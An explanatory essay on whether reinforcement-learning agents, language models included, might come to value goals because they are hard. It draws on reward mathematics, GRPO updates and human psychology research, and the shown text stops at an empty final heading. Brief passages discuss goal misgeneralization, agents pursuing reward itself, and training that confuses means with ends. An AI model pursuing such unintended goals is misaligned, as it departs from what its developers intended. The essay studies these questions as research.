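# When learned agents value goals partly because they are hard to achieve

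## What it means to value a goal because it is hard

People often value an outcome more because it was unlikely or took great effort or sacrifice to reach. It is an open question whether agents trained by reinforcement learning can come to do the same. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and more recently large language models.

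Suppose a robot arm can fetch a ball from an open tray or a narrow jar, and either ball is worth one point. The arm succeeds in 9 out of 10 attempts with the tray and 1 out of 10 with the jar. Which ball will it reach for after training?

The success probability, p, is the chance that a given agent would achieve an outcome if it tried now. Difficulty is one minus p, so it is 0.1 for the tray and 0.9 for the jar. The payoff is what the outcome is worth apart from how hard it was to reach, which is one point in both cases. If the arm valued the ball in the jar more because it is hard to get, with the payoff unchanged, that extra value would be a difficulty premium.

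### How a learning agent ranks two goals

Training gives the agent a number called the reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. It notes that this is an instance of maximizing expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible result by its probability, adding these up, and choosing the option with the largest total. For a goal that the agent either reaches or misses, a common choice is a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. If the agent reaches the goal with probability p, the expected reward of an attempt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

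So the tray is worth 0.9 and the jar 0.1. An agent that maximizes reward goes to the tray, and it would switch only if the reward for the ball in the jar were more than nine points. Ordinary reward maximization therefore predicts the opposite of a difficulty premium. Many agents also discount later rewards, which lowers the value of a hard goal further if it takes longer to reach. With a discount of 0.99 per step, by the overview's calculation, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

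The arm has to learn these probabilities from experience. It learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation, and corrects the estimate after every attempt. The correction depends on the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose the arm's estimates are already right, 0.9 for the tray and 0.1 for the jar, and each correction moves an estimate by a tenth of the error. A success with the jar gives an error of 0.9 and raises the jar's estimate from 0.10 to 0.19. A success with the tray gives an error of 0.1 and raises the tray's estimate from 0.90 to 0.91, so the rare success has nine times the effect. But each miss at the jar gives an error of −0.1, and in ten typical attempts nine such misses cancel the one success, so the jar's estimate hovers around 0.1.

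Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, trace this way of learning to Rescorla and Wagner's model of animal conditioning, in which the strength of an association changes in proportion to the gap between what the animal expected and what it got. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes how engineers use the same kind of prediction error to estimate an action's advantage. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the advantage as how much better an action is, on average, than following the current policy. If the arm picks the tray half the time, it averages 0.5 points, so the tray has an advantage of +0.4 and the jar has an advantage of −0.4. Training then shifts the policy toward the tray.

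### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The agent values hard goals" can mean that the reward contains a difficulty term. An engineer might give eleven points for the ball in the jar, to get the arm to practise there. The jar's expected reward would then be 1.1, and the arm would go to it, as any reward maximizer would. In this sense, the phrase describes how the goals are scored. A difficulty term may not even change behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a classic result on "reward shaping", the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. If the added reward takes a form in which the agent loses by slipping back whatever it gained by moving forward, the best policy does not change.

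The phrase can also mean that hard-won successes change the agent more. In the example above, success produces an error of 0.9 for the jar and 0.1 for the tray. But a large correction does not necessarily produce a high value. Just after its lucky success, the jar's estimate is 0.19, still far below the tray's.

Valuing a goal because it is hard can also mean that the trained agent chooses the harder of two goals when both give the same reward. Only this sense describes a difficulty premium in the agent itself. A difficulty term in the reward, or an outsized reaction to rare successes, might cause such a premium, but whether either does is an empirical question. Researchers disagree about the general link between an agent's reward and its goals. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts the view that trained agents will pursue reward itself only under narrow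 conditions with the reply that they do so under a broad range of algorithms. Agents also sometimes stay competent in new situations while pursuing something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Difficulty could be what such agents pursue instead.

Abel and Ho give another reason to look at an agent's choices. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Two scoring schemes can assign quite different numbers and still rank every course of action the same way, so the numbers matter only through the preferences they represent.

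### What a premium would do to choices

A difficulty premium can be hard to see in an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p and values a success at 1 + k(1 − p), where k sets the size of the premium. It gets the premium only when it succeeds, so an attempt is worth p + kp(1 − p) on average. That is 0.9 + 0.09k for the tray and 0.1 + 0.09k for the jar. The jar has the larger premium, but the arm succeeds at it so rarely that the premium adds the same amount to the average value of both goals, and the tray stays ahead by 0.8 however large k is.

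The premium does affect other choices. With k = 2, a certain success is worth 1 and a goal with p = 0.75 is worth 1.125, so the agent chooses the moderately hard goal over the certain one. As k grows, the success probability it most prefers falls toward one half but never below it. An agent that valued hard attempts, whether or not they succeeded, would value each goal at p + k(1 − p) and would take the jar whenever k exceeded 1. An agent that picks the tray over the jar may therefore still have a premium, so a fair test has to try several success probabilities, including pairs of a near-certain goal and a moderately hard one.

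Choosing a 75 percent chance of something you want over the certainty of getting it conflicts with the independence axiom, a basic rule of decision theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which goals an agent can pursue by maximizing expected reward, and this axiom is one of its conditions. Under the axiom, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin flip with a banana in place of the apple, however the coin is weighted. Likewise, an agent that prefers a ball to no ball must prefer a sure ball to a 75 percent chance of one, but the agent with k = 2 prefers the 75 percent chance.

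So no reward attached to outcomes alone can produce a preference for improbability as such. But Bowling and colleagues define goals over the whole history of what an agent observes and does, and that history usually contains visible signs of difficulty. The jar looks different from the tray, and an olympiad problem reads differently from a times table. A reward can be attached to those signs, and an agent that learned to favour them would in most situations look as if it favoured difficulty.

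### Improbability, effort, novelty and scarcity

Effort is one of several properties that often accompany a low probability of success and are easy to mistake for it. *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, a psychological study, uses a definition of effort as "the intensification of mental or physical activity", usually in the service of a goal. A task can take a lot of effort and still be likely to succeed, like copying out a telephone directory. Success can also be unlikely when almost no effort is involved, as with a lottery ticket. People often confuse the two, and the same study cites evidence that they judge short, error-prone tasks more effortful than longer, easier ones.

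Novelty depends on what the agent has met before. Barto and colleagues distinguish it from surprise, which requires an expectation that events then contradict, and note that something can be unanticipated without being "un-experienced". *Novelty is not surprise* builds this distinction into a model of human exploration, in which surprise measures how unexpected the next state is given the current state and the action, while novelty measures how rarely that state has occurred. After a thousand attempts at the jar, the arm has held that ball about a hundred times, so success is familiar but still improbable. Going through an unlocked door into a room the arm has never entered would be new but easy.

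Scarcity depends on how much of a thing exists compared with how many want it. A scarce thing can still be easy to get. A library may own the only surviving copy of a book, and a reader with a ticket can have it on the desk in ten minutes. Scarcity lowers p only when others are competing for the same thing, but this happens often enough to make a difficulty premium hard to detect.

### When difficulty is honest evidence of payoff

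An agent might choose hard goals because they were more valuable in the world it learned from. For example, suppose a research field starts with 400 open problems, 100 of each kind: easy and important, easy and trivial, hard and important, hard and trivial. At the start, hard problems are as likely to be important as easy ones. Researchers work on the easy, important problems first and solve 90 of them. Of the 110 easy problems left, 10 are important, or about 9 percent, compared with half of the 200 hard ones. A newcomer can now reasonably treat difficulty as a sign of importance without valuing difficulty itself.

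In real choices, too, larger payoffs tend to be less likely. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, compared payoffs with probabilities in several settings. In American roulette, a bet on one number pays 35 to 1 and wins one time in 38, while a bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. They found the same inverse relation in 34,443 bets on British horse races and in the pricing of life insurance. It was weaker (a correlation of −0.39) among bulls whose semen is sold to dairy farmers, where the bulls expected to produce the most profitable daughters tended to have lower conception rates.

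Bookmakers and casinos set their odds, but larger prizes can be harder to win even when nobody sets the odds. Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues (2018), in *The ecology of competition*, derive this relation from competition alone, since larger prizes attract more competitors. Fishing boats, for example, spread out until the number of boats in each place is proportional to the total amount of fish there, which is the number of fish times their size. A boat's chance of a catch is proportional to the number of fish divided by the number of boats, so the number of fish cancels out and the chance is inversely proportional to the size of the fish.

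When the probability of success, p, times the payoff is the same for every goal, a plain reward maximizer has no reason to prefer hard goals or easy ones. If it leans toward hard goals, it loses no expected reward, so the lean is not evidence that it places extra value on difficulty.

Pleskac and colleagues also say the relation should not hold for things in unlimited supply, such as air, or before competitors have settled into their places. They say it weakens when competitors are few or cannot tell rich places from poor ones. Many training tasks for AI agents seem to fall outside the theory, since no rival is using up the easy ones and a correct answer to a simple sum can earn the same reward as a correct proof. An agent that learned "hard means valuable" from human writing could apply the rule where it is false.

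Using difficulty as a clue to payoff is different from valuing it for its own sake, but training can confuse the two. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want in itself with what they want as a means to something else. A scorer who rewards hard problems because they tend to matter may produce an agent that seeks hard problems whether they matter or not. Once the payoff is known, an agent that used difficulty only as a clue can ignore it, while one that values difficulty for its own sake still leans toward the harder goal.

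### The fixed-payoff test

A test for a difficulty premium should therefore hold the payoff fixed, vary the probability of success, and observe what the agent chooses, although each of these is harder to do than it sounds.

The payoffs have to be equal in the agent's own estimation as well as in fact. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more* (Bioud, Tasu and colleagues, 2022) offers a good model for the design. Volunteers saw treadmill routes of varying speed and slope, each paired with a sum between one cent and five euros that was chosen independently of how tiring the route was. After every block of trials, the experimenters drew one trial at random and had the volunteer run the route chosen in it. People still rated the better-paid routes as more tiring, though the effect was small. Bioud and colleagues raise the possibility that the bias also runs the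 other way, so that people expect a larger reward from an action that is visibly more effortful. Similarly, a language model told that "both tasks are worth one point" might still treat the harder one as more important, and an experimenter should check for that before calling its choice a premium on difficulty.

The experimenter has to measure the agent's own probability of success by letting it attempt each task many times, because tasks that people find hard may be trivial for a model, and vice versa. The same problem arises among people. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found a strong overall preference for the easier task, and argues that some of those who pick the harder one may not find it harder. Length, effort and novelty should also be the same for both options, or the experimenter cannot tell whether the agent is responding to difficulty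 or to one of these.

Asking an agent what it prefers is a weak substitute for observing what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and required them to carry out the one they picked, because stated and actual preferences can differ. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method with 1,500 pairs. Both studies randomized the order of the options, which was necessary because several models in Wang and colleagues' study strongly favoured an option for its position alone. In one of their experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same chore, such as sorting a list alphabetically. This comes close to the fixed-payoff test but does not meet it, because doubling a list adds work as well as chances to make a mistake.

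An agent that is still learning may also choose the jar for practice, giving up points now to succeed more often later. This is sensible exploration, but it looks the same as a difficulty premium while the agent is learning. The experimenter can tell the two apart by stopping the learning and offering the choice again.

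## Why people value what is hard to get

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how difficulty affects what people value. They have found that people value some things more because they struggled to get them, but avoid most struggle when they have a choice.

### Atkinson's model

The best-known mathematical account comes from the American psychologist John Atkinson. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, assumed that the pride people take in a success grows in proportion to its difficulty. If p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, succeeding is worth 1 − p. The pull toward a task is then the strength of the person's motive to achieve, multiplied by the chance of success and by what success is worth:

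motivation = M × p × (1 − p)

With M set to 1, the model gives these values:

| Chance of success (p) | Worth of success (1 − p) | Pull toward the task, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Success at the hardest of these tasks is worth nine times as much as success at the easiest, but people are equally drawn to both. They are most drawn to tasks of middling difficulty, so someone who chooses one of those may still place the highest value on succeeding at the hardest.

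The last column is the earlier premium term, kp(1 − p), without the payoff. Atkinson's achiever is motivated only by pride, and so prefers goals with exactly a one-half chance of success.

Atkinson treated fear of failure the same way. Failing at an easy task is humiliating and failing at a very hard one is not, so he set the value of failure at −p. Since the chance of failing is 1 − p, the expected pain is again p(1 − p), multiplied by the strength of the person's fear. Subtracting this from the pull of success gives a net pull of (motive to achieve − fear of failure) × p(1 − p). If fear is stronger, the person wants to avoid every task, especially those of middling difficulty. If they have to pick one, they should choose either the easiest, where failure is unlikely, or the hardest, where failure is not humiliating. A person may therefore choose a nearly hopeless goal to avoid embarrassment,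 not because they value difficulty.

The model also predicts how interest changes with experience. An achiever who keeps succeeding at a task that starts at even odds gets bored as p rises and moves on to something harder. Failing at a task that looked easy makes it more appealing at first, because p drops toward one half. Someone who fears failure and fails at the easiest task may jump straight to the hardest.

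Atkinson reported several early experiments that fit the model. His colleague David McClelland had five-year-olds throw rings at a peg from any distance they chose. Children who scored high on a measure of achievement motivation tended to stand a modest distance away, while low scorers more often stood very close to the peg or so far away that they could hardly succeed. In another experiment, Atkinson offered female students a small prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks and varied the odds by telling them how many people were competing for how many prizes. Both high and low scorers did best at the intermediate odds, as the model predicts for people who cannot choose their task. He and his colleagues also offered gambles with the same average winnings, such as a guaranteed 30 cents or a one-in-six chance of $1.80. High scorers chose middling odds more often than low scorers did, even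 though no skill was involved.

Atkinson's theory predicted a peak at even odds, but high scorers in the ring-toss and prize experiments responded most strongly to a chance of about one in three. Atkinson suggested that people with a strong motive to achieve overestimate their chances, so that one in three feels like one in two. He added this assumption after seeing the results, but later studies that measured people's expectations more carefully also found that they preferred odds close to even. A bigger weakness is that none of these experiments measured how much people valued success. Atkinson assumed the 1 − p rule, and other motives can also produce a peak in the middle.

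### Middling tasks as tests, and hard goals as spurs

The psychologist Yaacov Trope argued that people pick moderately difficult tasks because they are curious about their own ability and can learn more about it from the result. Suppose skilled players make a certain basketball shot 70 percent of the time and unskilled players make it 30 percent of the time. You can tell from a few attempts which kind of player someone is. You learn much less from a shot that the two groups make 99 and 95 percent of the time, or from one that almost everybody misses. In *Difficulty and Diagnosticity as Determinants of Choice among Tasks* (1975), Trope and Philip Brickman varied a task's difficulty separately from how well it distinguished high ability from low. People preferred the tasks that distinguished ability better. If that is why they usually choose tasks with even odds, we can explain their choices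 without assuming that they value a goal more because it is hard.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) reviews decades of research on how people perform once they have accepted a goal. In experiments, people with specific, hard goals outperformed people told to do their best. Performance kept rising with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limit of their ability or stopped caring about the goal. This conflicts with Atkinson's prediction that people try hardest when they have an even chance of success, but it does not show how much they value the result. A warehouse worker may pack more boxes with a target of 100 than with a target of 60 without caring more about the boxes.

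### How a prize looks just before the attempt

In the 1980s the psychologist Jack Brehm and his collaborators asked people how attractive a prize was. Brehm, Wright and colleagues (1983), in *Perceived difficulty, energization, and the magnitude of goal valence*, proposed that the body mobilizes only as much energy as a task requires, and that a goal looks more attractive the more energy a person has mobilized for it. An easy goal requires little energy, and the body mobilizes none for a hopeless one because there is no point in trying. A goal should therefore look most attractive when it is hard but possible.

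*The Intensity of Motivation* (Brehm and Self, 1989) describes one experiment in which students could earn a dollar by solving 8 out of 10 mathematics problems in ten minutes. The experimenters told some students that the problems were at first-year high school level, others that they were at second-year college level, and others that they were at mathematics PhD level. Just before starting, the students who expected college problems rated the dollar as more desirable than either of the other groups did. The PhD group did not report being angry, so resentment at an impossible task does not seem to explain their low ratings.

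This is close to the fixed-payoff test, since every student could win the same prize, a dollar, but the students rated the prize instead of choosing between tasks. The effect was also short-lived. In a repeat of the study, some students rated the dollar after the problems instead of before, and those who had done the harder set no longer found it more attractive. In a similar experiment, people could avoid electric shocks by memorizing nonsense syllables. When the task was about to begin, a harder task made the shocks seem more unpleasant, up to the point where the task looked impossible. A 25-minute wait removed the effect.

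Physical measurements support the idea that the extra appeal comes from preparing to make an effort. In *Task Difficulty, Cardiovascular Response, and the Magnitude of Goal Valence*, 64 young women expected an easy, moderately difficult or extremely difficult memory task with a small reward for doing well. Both their systolic blood pressure and their ratings of the reward were highest before the moderately difficult task.

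How hard a prize can be to win before it becomes less attractive depends on the prize. Brehm and Self describe an experiment by Paul Biner in which people had to memorize 3, 8 or 45 nonsense syllables to win either a dollar or a record album. The dollar was most attractive at 8 syllables and less so at 45, while the album was equally attractive at 8 and 45.

Brehm's results and Atkinson's model differ on very hard goals. In Atkinson's model, the value of success keeps rising as success becomes less likely, and only the motivation to act falls. In Brehm's experiments, the prize itself becomes less attractive. Part of the difference may come from the range of odds, since Atkinson's table stops at a one-in-ten chance of success and Brehm's undergraduates facing doctoral mathematics presumably thought their chances were lower.

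### Value added after the effort

Other experiments measured how people feel about something they already have. In the classic 1959 study, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex and randomly split them into three sets of 21. One set had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to show that they would not be too embarrassed to take part. Another read five mild words, and the third read nothing. Each woman then listened on headphones to what she thought was the group's live discussion. It was a recording, made as dull as possible, of students mumbling about the sexual characteristics of lower animals.

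The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average total was 166.7 with no initiation, 171.1 after the mild one and 195.3 after the severe one. (The published subtotals for the no-initiation group add up to 170.1, but the pattern is the same with either figure.) Random assignment rules out the explanation that only people who were keen to join would put up with a severe initiation.

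But the difficulty in this experiment was embarrassment, not a low chance of success, since every woman who took the test passed it. The effect also varies in strength. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward just for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people had received the reward. And when researchers compared two real organizations, one with a severe initiation and one with a mild one, they found no support for the idea that a more severe initiation makes newcomers like a group more.

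Physical work can also make people value a product more. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, gave some people a flat-packed storage box to assemble and others the same box ready-made. Each person then named the most they would pay for it, and bought it if a randomly drawn price was no higher. Builders offered 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents. In another experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and offered 23 cents for their own work. Other people offered 5 cents for those creations and 27 cents for ones made by experts.

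The extra value depended on finishing the object. When pairs of people each built a small Lego set, they bid 84 cents for their own and 42 cents for their partner's. When they built the set and then took it apart, the bids were 43 and 29 cents, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who had to stop two steps before finishing a box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. Working longer did not by itself raise the bids, since the people who took their Lego apart had spent more time on it than those who left it whole.

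The extra value people place on things they have finished building resembles a premium that an agent receives only on success. But it is a premium on work rather than on a high risk of failure, because most adults who start assembling a small storage box will finish it. Norton and colleagues suggest that people enjoy feeling that they made something happen, which may have little to do with how likely they were to fail.

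Pigeons may also value things more when they are harder to get. Clement, Feltus, Kaiser and Zentall (2000) trained pigeons to peck a key either once or 20 times. The bird then saw two colours and got food for pecking the right one. The pair of colours depended on the number of pecks, but the food was always the same. When the birds could later choose between the two colours that had earned food, about 69 percent of the time they picked the one that had followed 20 pecks. Zentall and his colleagues called this a "work ethic". However, Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007) and Arantes and Grace (2008) failed to reproduce the result. Zentall has answered that the birds in those studies needed more training.

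*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018), a review of research on effort, cites findings in starlings and even locusts similar to those in pigeons. Several laboratories have also measured how rats press levers and lick, and found that they value food more after working hard for it.

### Dissonance, contrast and learned industriousness

Aronson and Mills explained their result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that conflicting thoughts make people uncomfortable, so they change one of them to remove the conflict. For example, "I went through something horrible to join this group" conflicts with "this group is boring". The horrible experience is hard to deny, so the person decides the group is interesting. On this account, good pay should weaken the effect, because someone who did it for the money has no conflict to resolve. Inzlicht and colleagues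 report that many of the classic studies found this.

Dissonance is a poor explanation for the effect in locusts, which presumably do not justify their past decisions to themselves. It also fails to explain why students who had just worked through college mathematics for a dollar did not rate the dollar any higher, even though they had effort to justify.

Researchers who work with animals usually explain this by contrast. Effort leaves an animal tired or hungry, so the same food brings a larger improvement. Suppose a meal always brings a bird to a comfort level of 10. A bird that pecked once starts at 8 and gains 2, while a bird that pecked 20 times starts at 5 and gains 5. If the bird learns to value a colour by the size of the gain, it will prefer the colour that came after hard work. If this explanation is right, anything else unpleasant before the meal should have the same effect.

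According to Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, the feeling of effort comes to signal reward, as a bell can signal food, because larger rewards often take more effort in daily life. After enough pairings, effort becomes less unpleasant or even rewarding, and the theory predicts that this change will carry over to new tasks. In one experiment that Inzlicht and colleagues cite, rats that had earned rewards for pressing a lever hard later persisted longer at running down an alley than rats rewarded for light presses. Schoolchildren and college students rewarded for demanding tasks also worked harder on unrelated tasks afterwards.

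Dissonance and contrast raise the value of what effort produces, while learned industriousness raises the value of the effort itself. Inzlicht and colleagues express this difference in equations, where the value of an effort is the probability-weighted value of its possible outcomes plus the value of the effort itself. In one version, effort magnifies the outcome, so an outcome worth V becomes V + w × effort × V. If w is 0.1 and the effort is 3, a gain of $10 feels like a gain of $13, and a loss of $10 feels like a loss of $13. In the other version, people get a reward for the effort, minus its disutility, whether or not they succeed.

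People may value the product of their effort more because they worked for it, or they may value effort itself. These possibilities match the two kinds of difficulty premium described earlier, one given only on success and one given for every attempt. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for the first possibility than for the second.

### Avoided effort and sour grapes

When the rewards are equal, people and animals usually take the easier option. Psychologists have called this the law of least work since the 1940s. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more physical work, and people will accept less money to avoid a demanding mental task. The evidence that effort adds value has not overturned this rule. Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht still take it as their starting point in a set of 12 studies with 1,957 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in *Inside the Mind*,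 a digest of recent research (Lewis, 2026).

Some researchers think people avoid only wasted effort. Neuroscience News reports an argument that people prefer the easier path only when the rewards are strictly equal, and that this preference disappears once the extra benefit justifies the work. The same report notes that children of about six smile more after achieving something difficult than something easy. Even on this view, people choose the easier task when rewards are equal, as the fixed-payoff test requires them to be.

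People can also stop wanting something because they cannot have it. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People's wants shift to fit what is available, without their noticing or intending it. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can get, as an athlete might after a career-ending injury. He also describes the opposite pattern, wanting something because it is out of reach, which he calls counteradaptive preference.

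Brehm's experiments come close to testing for sour grapes, the tendency to devalue what one cannot get. Students who faced impossible problems rated the dollar prize lower than students who faced hard ones did. But they did not clearly rate it lower than students who faced easy problems did, so the prize may simply have lacked the extra appeal of a challenge when the problems were impossible. To show sour grapes, an experimenter would need people's ratings of the prize from before they learned that it was out of reach.

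### When effort adds value

The effect of effort on a reward's value seems to depend heavily on whether the effort is still to come or already done. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, asked 91 people to choose repeatedly between money and a mug worth 15 Polish zlotys, or about four dollars. The mug came with a climb of between 45 and 270 stairs. Some people chose as though the climb was still ahead, others as though they had already done it. For those who used a real stair machine and could win a real mug, a longer climb ahead made the mug less attractive, while a longer climb in the past made it more attractive. When the mug and the stairs were imaginary, a longer climb made the mug less attractive whether it was ahead or in the past.

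The design weakens the result about past effort. Everyone who used the machine climbed the same 270 steps before choosing, and the experimenters then told them how many of those steps had "earned" the mug on each round. So the choices may reflect what people believe about effort and value more than the effect of having worked harder. The researchers also did not preregister the study by publishing their analysis plan in advance.

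Individuals also differed a lot. Marcowski and colleagues estimated how each person's valuation changed with the number of stairs. When the climb was still ahead, valuation fell steadily with more stairs in 41 percent of cases and rose steadily in 8 percent. When the climb was already done, it fell steadily in 25 percent and rose steadily in 16 percent. In the remaining cases it changed direction, for example rising for a short climb and falling for a long one. An average over such a group can hide the fact that some people like effort and others dislike it.

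The prospect of effort can make people value a goal more, but the clearest cases are unusual. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave more to a charity when raising money for it meant a five-mile run instead of a picnic. Making the run longer did not seem to add much. When the experimenters pointed out an easy way to raise money for the same cause, people became less willing to choose the hard one, because it feels pointless to suffer for something you could get without suffering. People with a high need for cognition, a stable trait, also seek out demanding mental work and need less payment to do it.

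People are most likely to value something more for the effort it took when they have finished it and good pay doesn't explain why they made the effort. They are least likely to do so when they compare two equal future rewards and can see that one is easier to get. The fixed-payoff test puts an agent in the second situation, so even a person who treasured a hard-won prize might fail it.

Effort may not add value of its own, even in the favourable cases. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, consider three ways of resolving the puzzle. People may mistake their pleasure in an outcome for pleasure in the effort. They may seek effort only for the rewards that usually follow it. Or both liking and disliking effort may be useful, because together they keep a creature from doing too little or too much. If the second explanation is right, effort is only a clue to payoff,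 and there is no difficulty premium to explain.

### Is it a mistake to value difficulty?

The women who overrated a tedious discussion were surely making a mistake, because their embarrassment had not made it any more interesting. People can make a similar error when judging each other's work, which they tend to rate more highly if they think it took longer. But a mountaineer who values a climb because it is hard need not be wrong about anything, since the mountaineer values the climbing itself and knows that the effort doesn't improve the view.

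The philosopher Gwen Bradford defends this attitude in *Achievement* (2015). She defines an achievement as a difficult process through which someone competently brings about a result. A process is difficult if it requires intense effort, so winning the lottery is not an achievement, however unlikely it is. Bradford argues that difficulty is part of what makes achievements valuable, because overcoming it exercises the will. The will, like reason, is one of the capacities that make us what we are, and Bradford holds that exercising those capacities well is good in itself. This would explain why running a marathon can be worthwhile even when it serves no practical purpose.

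People sometimes value difficulty that could be avoided. Mountaineers admire people who climb Everest without bottled oxygen, and games are full of unnecessary obstacles. An obvious objection is that, if difficulty adds value, a climber could improve a climb by carrying a rucksack full of bricks, but these examples make that idea less absurd than it sounds.

A stronger objection is that people may value skill rather than effort. Suppose two pianists play the same sonata equally well, one with great strain and the other with ease. If effort is what counts, the strained performance is the greater achievement, yet many listeners would admire the easy one at least as much. Hard tasks usually take skill, so difficulty is good evidence of it, except when a gifted person finds a hard piece easy. On this view, someone who values the strain itself makes the same mistake as a researcher who keeps choosing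 hard problems after learning that the problems do not matter.

Bradford's defenders can reply that the easy performance probably took years of practice, but this does not help if the gifted pianist also practised less. They can also say that the easy performance has other merits, such as beauty. That may be right, but it gives up the idea that difficulty accounts for what we admire in that performance. Difficulty could still add something to the harder performance, and I would not expect any experiment on what people prefer to settle whether it does.

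## How improbable successes change a learning agent

When the robot arm got a ball out of the jar, its estimate changed nine times as much as after a success with the tray. Rare successes have this larger effect in many forms of reinforcement learning. Whether they could give an agent a difficulty premium depends on what they change in the agent and how much of that change survives further training. Engineers can also add a bonus to the reward for unlikely answers, or use the prediction error as the reward, but here every success earns one point.

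### Atkinson's formulas in a learning rule

Suppose an agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, and correctly expects to succeed with probability p. Its prediction error is 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure. Atkinson used the same expressions for the pride of succeeding and the humiliation of failing. The prediction errors cancel on average, so an accurate estimate stays where it is.

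A policy can still improve when its estimates are accurate. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, a logit θ, which sets its chance of success through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A logit of 0 gives even odds, and a logit of −2.2 gives a 10 percent chance. After each attempt, a policy-gradient method changes θ in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the rate at which the log-probability of the outcome changes with θ. That rate is 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure.

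A success therefore raises θ by (1 − p)², times a learning rate. A failure raises it by p², since the two minus signs cancel. (Failing makes the agent less likely to repeat whatever failed, and here the only alternative is to succeed.) Weighting each change by its probability gives the expected step:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected step follows Atkinson's motivation curve, which peaks at even odds. When the probability of success, p, is 0.1, the expected step is 0.09, and the rare successes account for 0.081 of it. The expected step is also 0.09 at p = 0.9, but there the rare failures account for 0.081.

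The similarity between the formulas is not evidence that people and learning agents share a psychology. The expression p(1 − p) is the variance of any yes-or-no outcome, so it appears in many unrelated places. Atkinson assumed that success is worth 1 − p, while in the learning rule 1 − p is the reward for success minus the average reward. His curve also predicts which task a person will choose, whereas the agent's curve gives the expected improvement from one attempt at a task that somebody else may have chosen. The shape of the agent's curve also depends on θ being the logit of the probability of success. If θ were the probability itself, the expected step would be the same at every difficulty.

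### What GRPO does with a rare success

Engineers often train language models to reason with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes how it works. The model answers each question several times, and an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. To get an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from that answer's mark, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks, a measure of how much they differ.

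Suppose one answer in ten is right. The average mark is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.9/0.3 = 3 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.33. If nine in ten are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one has an advantage of −3. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives the general formulas, √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, where p is the fraction of answers that are right. GRPO therefore magnifies a rare failure on an easy question as much as a rare success on a hard one.

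Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's whole update for a question equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong answers. For the single logit and a large group, the update is √(p(1 − p)). It would be p(1 − p) if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation.

| Chance of success (p) | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Update with the division | Update without it |
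|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | −0.65 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | −1.53 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Each rare success changes the model a lot, but there are few of them, so the model still changes most on questions it gets right half the time. The division only narrows the gap. With it, the update for a question with p = 0.1 is 60 percent as large as for one with p = 0.5, up from 36 percent without it.

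### The difficulty bias

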